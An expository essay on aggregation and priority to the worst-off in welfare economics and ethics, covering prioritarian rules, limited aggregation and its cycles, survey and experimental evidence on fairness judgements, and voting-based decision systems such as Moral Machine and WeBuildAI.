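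The most natural step to reject is one where the worst-off person gains little and someone else loses a lot. A respondent can choose the handicapped person over one child because the handicapped person would gain a lot, and still deny that raising someone from 1 to 2 justifies lowering someone else from 20 to 10. This respondent rejects the equity axiom as a general principle, even though their answer to the base question agrees with it.

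One rule that works this way applies a concave function f to each person's well-being and adds up the results. A one-point gain adds more to the total if it goes to someone at 1 than to someone at 10. Philosophers call the view behind this rule prioritarianism. Unlike in Gaertner's rule, each person's contribution depends only on their own level, so the contributions of unaffected people cancel out.

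Suppose that option x raises the worst-off person from 1 to 5, and option y raises each of the others from 10 to 20. The switching point is the smallest whole number above

[f(5) − f(1)] / [f(20) − f(10)].

| Function | Worst-off person's gain | Gain to each other person | Others win from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being itself (plain sum) | 4 | 10 | 1 person |
| Natural logarithm | 1.609 | 0.693 | 3 people |
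| −1/well-being | 0.8 | 0.05 | 17 people |
| −1/(well-being squared) | 0.96 | 0.0075 | 129 people |

The third function gives an exact tie at sixteen people, and the fourth at 128. All four rules are transitive and satisfy Pareto, anonymity and separability. A respondent who switches at three people and another who switches at seventeen can therefore both be coherent while disagreeing about how much priority the worst-off deserve.

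In the chain above, the first step is an even trade under the logarithm, because one person's well-being doubles and another's halves. The second step is a net loss, because one person rises only from 2 to 3 while another falls from 20 to 10. Under the function −1/well-being, all three equity steps are net gains. But with seventeen people at 20 and the 4 points divided equally among seventeen steps, the last step is a net loss. It raises the worst-off person only from 4.76 to 5, a weighted gain of 0.01, while somebody else has a weighted loss of 0.05.

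Such rules require a meaningful zero as well as a comparison of gains. If we add 10 to everybody's well-being, the gains remain 4 and 10, but the switching point falls from three people to one for the logarithm and from seventeen to two for −1/well-being. Someone who uses these functions must be able to say what level of well-being counts as zero, and questionnaires of the Osnabrück kind do not include that question.

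A more serious objection is that many trivial gains can outweigh a grave loss. Under −1/well-being, raising someone from 20 to 20.01 is worth only about 0.000025, but 32,017 such gains are worth more than raising one person from 1 to 5. A steeper function increases the number of gains needed but does not remove the problem, because any positive gain outweighs a fixed loss if enough people receive it.

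### Many small gains against one grave loss

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) describe a tyranny of aggregation, in which tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. They prove that anyone who rejects this and accepts a condition called replication invariance has to accept maximin. Under maximin, a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies a substantial sacrifice by any number of well-off people, which is the tyranny of non-aggregation.

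The result matters to switchers because it replaces the equity axiom with a much milder priority for the worst-off. In the version by Fleurbaey and colleagues, for any gain to a worst-off person there is some loss so small that imposing it on all the best-off people is worthwhile, however many of them there are. Under their aggregation condition, which is also mild, imposing a loss on one person is an improvement if the loss is small enough and everyone else gains enough. Replication invariance requires that the ranking of two distributions stays the same when we replace each person with the same number of copies. For example, a rule that ranks (2, 6) above (3, 4) must also rank (2, 2, 6, 6) above (3, 3, 4, 4).

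Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the conflict with 100 poor people at 0 and 400 rich people at 200. If a gain of 3 to one poor person justifies a loss of 1 to each rich person, making this trade once for each poor person leaves the poor at 3 and the rich at 100. Each trade is an improvement, so the starting point cannot be better than the result unless the ranking is cyclic.

Now suppose that, in a society of five, a gain of 100 to each of four people justifies a loss of 3 to the fifth. Then (0; 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3; 100, 100, 100, 100). Copying everyone a hundred times turns these into the starting point and the result of the previous paragraph, respectively. By replication invariance, the starting point is therefore better, which contradicts the conclusion of the hundred steps.

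The priority condition looks weaker than it is because it applies to each step separately. A loss of 1 is trivial to someone at 200, but the same 400 people bear it a hundred times and end up with half of what they had. Restricting the condition to cases where the worst-off are very poor and the best-off very rich does not help, because the example is already such a case. Asking which options are permissible instead of which are better does not help either. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the corresponding conditions would forbid every option in the series.

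Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, but giving it up allows a compromise in which the number of people who gain matters only if their individual gains are large enough. The geometric Gini rule orders people from best-off to worst-off, multiplies their well-being by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds up the results. The worst-off person's weight is always one more than everyone else's combined. Suppose we can raise either one person from 1 to 5 or each of the others from 10 to 15. With one other person, the weighted gains are 8 and 5, so the rule favours the worst-off person. With two others they are 16 and 15, and with three they are 32 and 35, so the rule switches to favouring the others at three. If each of the others gained 4 points or less, the rule would favour the worst-off person however many others there were.

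The drawback is that copying everyone in a society can reverse a judgement. The geometric Gini rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5) by 16 to 15, but ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10) by 75 to 66, because its aversion to inequality grows with the population. Fleurbaey and colleagues allow that this might make sense, since the same gap leaves more people disadvantaged in a large society, but they doubt that it is a promising solution. They also consider keeping replication invariance and limiting aggregation to gainers who stay below a certain level, so that gains to the very rich would not be aggregated against losses to the very poor.

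Even without replication invariance, it matters whether a switching point is described as a number of people or as a share of the population. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2025) distinguishes two aggregation principles. One lets large gains to a fixed number of people outweigh a small loss to one person, whatever the size of society. The other requires the gainers to be a fixed share of the population. Sakamoto proves that the fixed-number principle conflicts with priority for the worst-off and weak Pareto, while the fixed-share principle is compatible with that priority, strong Pareto and anonymity.

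The conflict follows from combining many judgements that each seem reasonable. Suppose there are 11 poor people at 5 and 99 rich people at 100. Suppose also that a gain of 2 to one poor person justifies a loss of 1 to every rich person, and that a gain of 10 to each of three people justifies a loss of 1 to one person. Helping each poor person in turn brings the poor to 7 and the rich to 89. Each poor person then gives up 1 point three times, each time to give 10 points to every member of a different trio of rich people. The poor fall to 4 and the rich rise to 99. Every step is acceptable under the two judgements, but all 110 people end up worse off than at the start.

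The questionnaires do not show whether a respondent's switching point depends on the size of the society. In the story about the children, the third child brings the number of beneficiaries to three and their share of the group to three quarters. A respondent who switches there might require three beneficiaries in a society of any size, or might require more in a larger one.

### Counting only claims of similar strength

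Another way to resist the aggregation of trivial gains is to compare people's claims individually. Fleurbaey and colleagues examine a model, based on the work of the philosophers Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, in which the better of two options is the one whose strongest complaint is weaker. A person's complaint against an option is what they lose by not getting the other one, with extra weight if they are badly off. A badly-off person's strong complaint then outweighs any number of weaker ones. But numbers also make no difference when the complaints are nearly equal, so the model ranks saving one person from death above saving any number from paralysis.

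Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a view between these extremes called Aggregate Relevant Claims, a form of what philosophers call limited aggregation. A person has a claim if a decision affects their well-being. The claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. On this view, one should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving a life, but preventing any number of mild headaches cannot.

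Limited aggregation fits many people's judgements better than its rivals do. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list. Respondents said whether preventing some number of paraplegias should take priority over saving a young adult's life, and whether preventing some number of headaches should. Almost 64% answered yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as limited aggregation implies. Another 31% answered no to both, in line with maximin, and only 4% answered yes to both, as utilitarianism and prioritarianism imply. Voorhoeve cautions that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, because people interested in aggregation were more likely to respond. John Broome and Michael Huemer argue that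 the judgements that lead people to reject full aggregation are unreliable.

Voorhoeve also gives a reason for drawing the line between paraplegia and headaches. If you could use your own resources either to avoid becoming paraplegic or to save a stranger's life, saving the stranger would be admirable, but morality would allow you to put yourself first. You could not justify doing so to avoid a headache. In Voorhoeve's terms, a claim counts against a claim to life if others can sympathise with your wish to press it, as they can with paraplegia but not with a headache. John Halstead has objected that the adjustment is ad hoc and merely reproduces the judgements it is meant to explain. Voorhoeve replies that moral principles properly gain support both from judgements about cases and from deeper ideals, here equal concern for everyone's well-being and respect for the person with most at stake.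 The sympathy test supplies a reason beyond the verdicts on paraplegia and headaches, but the exact boundary still depends on a further judgement about how much self-concern morality permits.

### Cycles and added options

The main objection to limited aggregation is that it can produce cycles. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, gives an example with three options: saving one person from premature death (A), saving 100 people from serious injury (B), and saving a million people from headaches (C). She assumes that serious injuries are relevant to a death and headaches to a serious injury, but that headaches are not relevant to a death. She also assumes that 100 injuries outweigh one death and 1,000 headaches outweigh one injury. B then beats A, and C beats B, because a million headaches outweigh 100 injuries. But A beats C, because the headaches do not count against a death,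 so each option is worse than one of the others.

The complaint model also produces cycles, even though it never adds up different people's claims. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure complaints by differences in the square root of well-being and compare (1, 1, 15), (1, 0, 17) and (0, 0, 25). In a move from the third distribution to the second, the first person gains 1 on this measure and the last person loses 0.88, so the second distribution is better. In a move from the second to the first, the second person gains 1 and the last person loses 0.25, so the first distribution is better. But when the first and third are compared directly, the last person has a complaint of 1.13 against the first, while the other two each have a complaint of only 1 against the third, so the third is better. As in the example with 500 people, the same person bears a series of losses that are each acceptable but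 add up to one that is not.

Voorhoeve avoids the cycle by judging relevance against the whole set of options. When A, B and C are all available, the headaches don't count because they are too minor relative to a death. The 100 injuries remain relevant and outweigh the death, so one should choose B. This gives a definite answer, but it makes the choice between B and C depend on whether A is available. If saving the life becomes impossible, the headaches count again and C beats B, although nothing about the injuries or the headaches has changed. This is the same kind of drawback as the Borda count's sensitivity to added options.

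The sympathy test offers some defence. Whether people may reasonably press a claim about a headache depends on what others stand to lose, and a death is at stake only if somebody can prevent it. On this account, A is relevant to the choice between B and C even though it is not chosen. Critics can reply that the people with headaches then lose to the injured because of a third party whom nobody will save.

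Mann rejects this solution because it assumes that a satisfied claim is a reason for choosing an option overall. She argues that such reasons always favour one option over a particular alternative. A million headaches give us a reason to choose C over B, but not over A. One may choose any option that no other option beats in a direct comparison. A cycle has no such option, and the three verdicts alone do not settle the choice, so she proposes that it draw on a richer set of considerations about each pair. Her account keeps the original judgements but gives up transitivity. It will not satisfy Fleurbaey and colleagues, who regard the absence of cycles as a basic requirement on what counts as better.

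As Hart explains in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation must accept one of two odd results, even with only two options. Either a losing group can overtake a winning group by gaining fewer and weaker claims than the winning group gains, or two losing groups can win once they are merged and the two groups that beat them are merged too.

Mann's assumptions about the strength of claims can illustrate the first result. A million headaches outweigh 200 serious injuries. Suppose two young people facing death are added to the side with the headaches, and one older person facing death, whose claim is slightly weaker, is added to the side with the injuries. The headaches are now set against a death, so they no longer count. The 200 injuries still count, and they outweigh the two young people's deaths even without the older person's claim. The side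 with the injuries therefore wins, even though it received the smaller addition.

Hart denies that Horton's dilemma is fatal. The reversal occurs because headaches stop counting when someone on the other side could be saved from death. That same judgement first made limited aggregation attractive, so a defender can accept the reversal. But it is still a serious drawback for a view whose main appeal is its fit with intuitions about particular cases, because few people would expect a group to lose its lead by receiving the larger addition.

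## Other tests of the same judgements: context, shortcuts and trade-off questions

Intuitions about particular cases are weaker evidence for limited aggregation or its rivals if people reach them by simplifying a hard question, for example by ignoring one of the numbers. The Osnabrück students' answers cannot rule this out, because the students all read the same stories in the same order. Other experimenters have changed the story and kept the numbers, or asked for several judgements that should be consistent with each other.

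### Needs, tastes and beliefs

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) gave each respondent a single problem. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980, who found it at the end of their entrance examination. Two men, Jones and Smith, have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados and cannot trade afterwards. Each wants only to get as much of a certain vitamin as possible. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

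Other respondents saw a version in which the same numbers represented tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a version about beliefs, Jones thinks that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith thinks that each contains 50, and nobody knows who is right. The points in the table represent either milligrams (actual or believed) or the cents that the men would pay. The last three columns give the percentage of respondents who considered each division the most just.

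| Division | Points for Jones / Smith | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 600 / 600 | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| Jones 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 600 / 900 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Jones 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 800 / 800 | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| Jones 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 900 / 750 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Jones 12 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 1,200 / 600 | 2 | 35 | 7 |

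Maximin selects the division that gives both men 800, and the utilitarian sum selects the last one. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the maximin division when the question was about needs, but the utilitarian division was the most popular when it was about tastes. No rule that uses only the two men's utilities can produce both answers, because the utility formulas are the same in both versions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel checked nine rules from the economic literature, including market trading from equal shares and several models of bargaining, and all nine give the same result in both versions.

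One could label each problem as a matter of needs or of tastes and use a different rule for each. Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt that this would work outside invented examples. They mention a sculptor whose requirement for very expensive materials could count as a need, a taste or a condition of productive work.

A better reply for a defender of utilities is that the two versions may not contain the same utilities. The price someone will pay for a grapefruit measures how he trades fruit against money, and two men who would pay the same price may enjoy it to very different degrees. Jones and Smith are in the same tax bracket in the questionnaire, but a dollar may still be worth more to one of them than to the other.

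Another problem avoids this difficulty, because both men's benefits again concern health. Jones needs a vitamin that only grapefruit contain, and for every milligram of it his body uses up half a milligram of a second vitamin, which comes from avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. The two men can reach the same pairs of benefits as in the original problem, yet only 37% of 110 respondents chose 800 for each, compared with 82% in the original. Another 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, which 2% had chosen in the original. In the new problem, that division gives each man six avocados, the only fruit they both need, which may be why it looked fair. The questionnaire mistakenly left out the option of 900 and 750, but too few people had chosen it in the original for this to explain the difference.

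Yaari and Bar-Hillel also varied how much vitamin Smith absorbs from each grapefruit. Jones loses 100 milligrams with every grapefruit that goes to Smith instead, so the less Smith absorbs, the more Jones must lose to give Smith the same benefit. When Smith absorbed 50 milligrams from each fruit, 82% of respondents equalised the two men's vitamins. The share was still 82% at 20 milligrams but fell to 38% at 9.1 milligrams. Many respondents no longer sided with the worse-off man once helping him took enough from Jones, as happened at Osnabrück when the number of people losing out rose. Different people answered each version, so the figures do not show any one person's limit.

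Respondents did not give Smith the same compensation when his appetite for fruit fell. When they read that he would pay only 20 cents a pound, the share who equalised the two men's points fell from 28% to 6%, and the share who chose the greatest total rose from 35% to 47%.

The popularity of exact equality may come from a shortcut. Under a logarithmic prioritarian rule, the best option in the original problem is 1,200 and 600, and even under the much steeper −1/(well-being squared), it is 900 and 750. So someone who picks 800 and 800 must give the worse-off nearly absolute priority, value equality for its own sake, or just look for the row where the numbers match. The questionnaire listed the vitamins each man would receive, so the match was easy to find.

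Answers to the version about beliefs suggest that some respondents did the last of these. About half chose the division in which each man gets 800 milligrams by his own reckoning, although the two reckonings cannot both be right. If Jones is right, he gets 800 and Smith gets 400, and if Smith is right, Smith gets 800 and Jones gets 400. Respondents' comments confirmed that many were looking for the highest outcome with equal amounts. More than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students made the same choice after several weeks to think about it, so haste does not explain the result.

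Language models' answers to division problems also depend on whether they have to propose a division or pick one from a list. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe gave to people in 2007, running each problem 100 times per model. In a similar example, one person values goods a, b and c at 45, 20 and 35 points, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving c to the first person and a to the second, and discarding b, leaves both with 35 points. Giving a to the first and b to the second leaves them with 45 and 40, and this division is free of envy because neither would rather have the other's share. People often chose equal divisions, but the models rarely did unless the equal division was also free of envy. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had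 to pick the fairest division from a list, however, they consistently picked the equal one. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results may not hold for current ones. Tests of newer models should use both formats, since a model that would pick the equal division from a list may never propose it.

### Ignoring a difference that looks small

Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, looked for a shortcut people might use to choose between options that differ in how many people they help and how much each person gains. Someone using it first checks whether one option is better on one measure and at least as good on the other, and if so chooses it. If neither is, and the options look similar on just one measure, the person ignores that measure and decides by the other. Otherwise they have to choose some other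 way.

The 82 subjects, mostly students, chose which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. All the patients were in their mid-thirties, and treatment would restore them to perfect health. A health index showed their well-being without treatment, from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). The experimenters told subjects that a given gain on this index is equally good for a person at any starting level. Each subject made the same 16 choices three times, in random order. Voorhoeve and colleagues left out three people who repeatedly chose to help fewer patients and help each of them less.

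Five of the options formed a series, and subjects compared every pair. The last column gives the percentage of subjects who preferred an option to the next one down in at least two of the three rounds.

| Option | Patients | Well-being without treatment | Gain to each | Total gain | Preferred to the next option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.40 | 58% |
| B | 27 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.43 | 54% |
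| C | 19 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 2.47 | 52% |
| D | 15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.55 | 38% |
| E | 12 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 2.64 | |

A majority preferred A to B, although B helps people who are worse off and produces a larger total. Utilitarianism, leximin and every prioritarian rule between them therefore favour B. Limited aggregation also favours B, whether or not the claims of A's patients count as relevant. Voorhoeve and colleagues therefore write that the choice of A fits no standard theory of justice.

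Subjects chose differently when the options were further apart. Only 42% preferred A to C, and 23% preferred A to E. In another choice, they could help 10 patients at 0.05 or 50 patients at 0.80. Helping the larger group gives the greater total (10 against 9.5), but only 14% preferred it. About half of subjects sided with the better-off in the choice between A and B but with the worse-off in this one. If they cared about the worst-off in this choice, it is hard to see why they did not in the choice between A and B, where helping the worse-off would also have increased the total.

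To estimate how many people used the shortcut, Voorhoeve and colleagues matched each subject with the rule that predicted most of their choices. The shortcut was the best match for 42% of subjects, always helping the worse-off for 35%, always helping the larger group for 13%, and maximising total well-being for 5%. For another 5%, helping the worse-off and maximising total well-being matched equally well. The shortcut had an advantage because its standard of similarity could vary from person to person. When the researchers applied one standard to everyone, its share fell to 37%.

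Random mistakes could also produce many of these results. Subjects preferred A to B by 46 to 33, and 79 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. Voorhoeve and colleagues consider whether subjects were utilitarians who made mistakes because the totals were so close. They reasonably reject this, because so few subjects maximised the total in the easier choices. But the subjects could also have been prioritarians who made mistakes. If we weight well-being by its logarithm, B is better than A by only 3% and E is better than A by 21%, while helping the 10 very ill patients is worth more than two and a half times as much as helping the 50 healthier ones. A prioritarian would find the first choice hard and the last one easy, and would tend to switch as the subjects did.

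The cycles in subjects' preferences are open to a similar doubt. About 35% of subjects had cycles that the shortcut would explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and only 5% had other cycles. Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that random mistakes would produce both kinds equally often. That is true if mistakes are equally likely in every choice, but people probably make more of them when two options are nearly equal. For example, someone who really ranks C above B and B above A might choose wrongly half the time between neighbouring options and 30% of the time between A and C. They would then produce the cycle above 17.5% of the time and the reverse cycle only 7.5% of the time.

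Subjects' explanations are better evidence for the shortcut. About 40% justified their choice between A and B by the small difference in health gains, but nobody gave this reason when choosing between 10 and 50 patients. One subject wrote that A helped 21 more people and that the difference in severity was only 0.04. People who found A and B about equally good might also write this, so the explanations don't show how many subjects had stopped weighing the health gains, but they make it likely that a sizeable group had.

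Those people violated every standard theory only if they accepted the index. B has the larger total only if each of its patients gains at least 0.089, and the stated gain is 0.09. A subject who thought these patients would gain 0.08 should prefer A on utilitarian grounds, and on prioritarian grounds too unless the priority given to the worse off is very strong. Such private valuations can affect the results. When researchers in *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off* first had each participant value health states and then used those values to interpret the participant's choices, the preference for helping the worst-off was weaker than earlier research had suggested.

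The shortcut also did little harm to the group's final choice. Majority voting produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But E beats every other option, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and it also comes first under every standard theory. The Borda count gives the order E, D, C, A, B, and its only mistake is placing A above B. Questions about neighbouring options can mislead, but comparisons across the whole range corrected most of the resulting errors.

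It isn't clear how often people use this shortcut elsewhere. The classic evidence comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments on choices between gambles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. A later study of gambles, *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, found only one person among 136 who violated transitivity in two sets of choices in a way that fitted a single rule of this type, and that person's other answers contradicted the rule.

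The shortcut alone cannot explain the switches at Osnabrück. With one handicapped person and one child, the numbers are the same and the needs are very different, so the shortcut favours the handicapped person. With four children, the options differ in both number and need, so the shortcut gives no answer, and a student who switches to the children must have some other reason.

It may explain a different result, in which people prefer to concentrate benefits on a few. Voorhoeve and colleagues cite a survey in which most of the senior Canadian health professionals questioned would rather give 20 extra years of life to each of 500 cancer patients than one extra year to each of 10,000. Both options add 10,000 years in total, and the second spreads them more equally. If respondents compared the options patient by patient, one extra year may have looked much like none, so that only the 500 seemed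 to have anything at stake. Nobody had tested this explanation. If it is right, it also casts doubt on the judgement that no number of headaches outweighs a death, and limited aggregation partly rests on that judgement.

### Stating the number outright

Health economists often ask people to name a switching point themselves. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people would have to be helped in one way to equal the good of helping a given number in another. In *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001) asked how many people would have to be cured of blindness to equal the good of curing 10 people of both blindness and deafness. Someone who answers 20 is treating blindness alone as half as bad as both conditions. The World Bank and others have used such answers to decide how heavily to weight each disease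 in their statistics.

Three answers of this kind can be checked for consistency. Suppose a respondent considers treating one person in state A as good as treating 10 in state B, and treating one in B as good as treating 10 in C. Treating one person in A should then be as good as treating 10 × 10 = 100 in C. If the respondent says 40 instead, the answers contradict each other. The third answer implies that treating 60 people in C is better than treating one in A, because treating 40 would be just as good. The first two imply the opposite, because treating 60 people in C is only as good as treating six in B, and it takes 10 in B to match one in A.

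In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade‐off responses*, Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) ran this check on master's students. The students compared all ten pairs formed from four chronic health states and a fatal one. Of the 39 students who were willing to make trade-offs and ranked the states consistently, none passed even a minimum version of the check. They did no better when the states were close in severity, or when none of the options prevented a death. Starting from 100 people instead of 10 did not help the 22 students who answered a second questionnaire.

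Someone might fail this check on principle, because it assumes that if one person in B is worth 10 in C, then six in B are worth 60 in C. This assumption resembles replication invariance, and someone whose concern for the worst-off depends on the size of the groups could reject it. Supporters of limited aggregation could also fail if they count lesser injuries against a paraplegia but not against a death. Their direct answer would then be larger than the product of their other two answers.

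Respondents' answers tend to err in the opposite direction. Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, interviewed 130 residents of York about five age groups of patients who would all die within days. Respondents ranked the groups by whom they would rather give five more years of life, then made trade-offs between the groups they had ranked first, third and fifth. In one version, they on average considered 100 people from the fifth-ranked group equivalent to 59 from the third, and 100 from the third equivalent to 52 from the first. These answers imply that 100 people from the fifth-ranked group are equivalent to about 31 from the first (0.59 × 0.52 × 100). When asked directly, respondents answered 43 on average, so they favoured their preferred age group less strongly than their other answers implied. Dolan and Tsuchiya report that about three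 quarters of respondents in an earlier study of different medical conditions deviated in the same way.

They suspect that respondents paid attention to the difference between the two numbers as well as to their ratio. The average direct answer exceeded the implied one by 30% when the questions started from 100 people, and by 48% when they started from 1,000. A ratio that seems acceptable when it means giving up 69 people may seem less acceptable when it means giving up 690. This could reflect a moral view about large losses of life, but it could just as well reflect difficulty with proportions.

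The averages agreed much better once Dolan and Tsuchiya excluded everyone whose direct answer showed a preference no stronger than one of their intermediate answers. They conclude that future studies should check for such mistakes. But the exclusion removes the people whose direct answers were too weak, so some improvement was bound to follow. In the version above, it removed 31% of the sample and lowered the average direct answer from 43 to 33, the same average that the remaining respondents' other answers implied. Even if the averages can be trusted, few individuals' answers passed the test.

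The order of the questions can matter even more than these inconsistencies. Ubel, Richardson and Baron (2002), in *Exploring the role of order effects in person trade-off elicitations*, asked how many people with paraplegia one would have to save to match the importance of saving 100 people without paraplegia. In one scenario the patients already had paraplegia, and in the other their life-threatening illness would cause it. Among people who gave numbers for both, the median answer varied with the order by a factor of nearly two for existing paraplegia and eight for new paraplegia. The effect was much smaller when the first question did not require a number. Ubel and colleagues infer that part of the effect was anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later answers towards it. Even if a moral principle might distinguish between the two groups of patients, it can hardly depend on which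 group a questionnaire mentions first.

The multiplicative failures probably also come more from difficulty with numbers than from views about justice. Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, found inconsistent ratios both in person trade-offs and when they asked only how large one loss of health was compared with another, without a choice between groups of people. According to Dolan and Tsuchiya, Baron and colleagues reduced the number of violations by pointing them out to respondents. People who revise their answers when they see the conflict are not defending a principle that requires the inconsistency, though some may have revised theirs only to satisfy the experimenter.

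Even consistent answers to trade-off questions can conflict with what people want for themselves when researchers use them to score individual lives. A common measure, the quality-adjusted life year, multiplies the years someone lives by a weight between 0 for death and 1 for full health. If respondents consider curing 20 people of a disability as good as saving one life, the implied weight for living with the disability is 0.95. Ten years with it then score 9.5, more than eight years in full health. If everyone, thinking only of their own life, would rather have the eight healthy years, the measure favours an outcome nobody wants, which violates Pareto optimality. *QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle* argues that models based on person trade-offs generally have this defect. The weight of 0.95 comes from a judgement about how to share treatment between people, and someone who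 makes that judgement may value their own health quite differently.

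## Kidneys and food donations: learning each person's rule and putting it to a vote

Disability weights merge a whole population's answers into one number for each condition. In another approach, researchers ask each person to choose between pairs of options, fit a separate model to predict each person's choices, and count the models' predictions as votes on new cases. Someone who answers fifty questions can therefore have a say in thousands of later decisions without seeing any of them.

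### Driverless-car dilemmas

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to choices a driverless car might face. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million visitors had made more than 18 million choices, or roughly 14 each.

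The model describes each option by 23 features. They include whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of twenty kinds of character, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog. Each voter has a weight for every feature, and an option's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The voter usually chooses the option with the higher score, but not always. The probability of choosing option x over option z is

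Φ(score of x − score of z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable. Because scores are sums, enough characters of one kind always outweigh one of another, as long as each of them counts for something. The model therefore gives every voter a switching point, including anyone who would never switch.

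A car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged all the voters' weights into a single model beforehand. They treat this model as a population whose rankings vary randomly around its scores, and they prove that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters. The option with the highest score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking. The Borda count is such a rule, and here it is no longer sensitive to added options. But the voting rules agree because the single model leaves out the disagreement between voters, and one set of scores can't produce a majority cycle.

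Averaging also gives more influence to voters who answer consistently. Suppose 60 voters choose to spare group A 70% of the time, while 40 voters choose group B 98% of the time. The model gives each of the 60 a score gap of 0.52 in favour of A and each of the 40 a gap of 2.05 in favour of B. The average gap is 0.51 in favour of B, so the averaged model spares B. If each voter's model instead cast one vote for the option it scored higher, A would win by 60 to 40. People who waver may care less, which could justify giving them less influence, but they may also waver because they see how much is at stake on both sides.

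Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaged model against a Borda vote among the separate models. The winners agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and in 95.1% of cases with ten. This check would not detect the problem with A and B, because the researchers drew each ranking at random from a voter's model. The 60 would sometimes rank B above A in the Borda vote too, and B would win with 57% support. The check also relies on the individual models being right. In simulations with artificial voters, the fitted models picked the true winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had answered 30 questions, and visitors to Moral Machine had answered about half as many. The researchers accepted that some visitors might be careless or inconsistent, but believed that much of this noise would cancel out when they combined the models.

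### Food donations in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used far fewer voters and asked them far more questions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, often the most convenient one, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

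The 23 participants were the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues relied on the staff of the recipient organisations to speak for them.

Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. The pairs varied in eight factors:

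- travel time from the donor
- number of clients
- access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median income there
- poverty rate there
- weeks since the organisation's last donation
- number of donations in the past three months
- whether the food was of a common type, such as bread

Lee and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear model as in the driverless-car study. Fifteen participants then wrote their own scoring rule, with points for each factor. After seeing how both models handled 50 new comparisons, they chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

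When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The software shows the top twelve recipients to a member of staff, who makes the final choice. Nearly all participants thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, so each staff member had about 15% of the votes and each donor less than 2%. Wavering between two recipients doesn't reduce a participant's influence on the result, because their model submits a ranking either way.

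Lee and colleagues ran 1,760 past donations through the system. The Gini index in the table ranges from 0 (every organisation receives the same number of donations) to 100 (one organisation receives them all).

| Measure | Staff's actual choices | Vote of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
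| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

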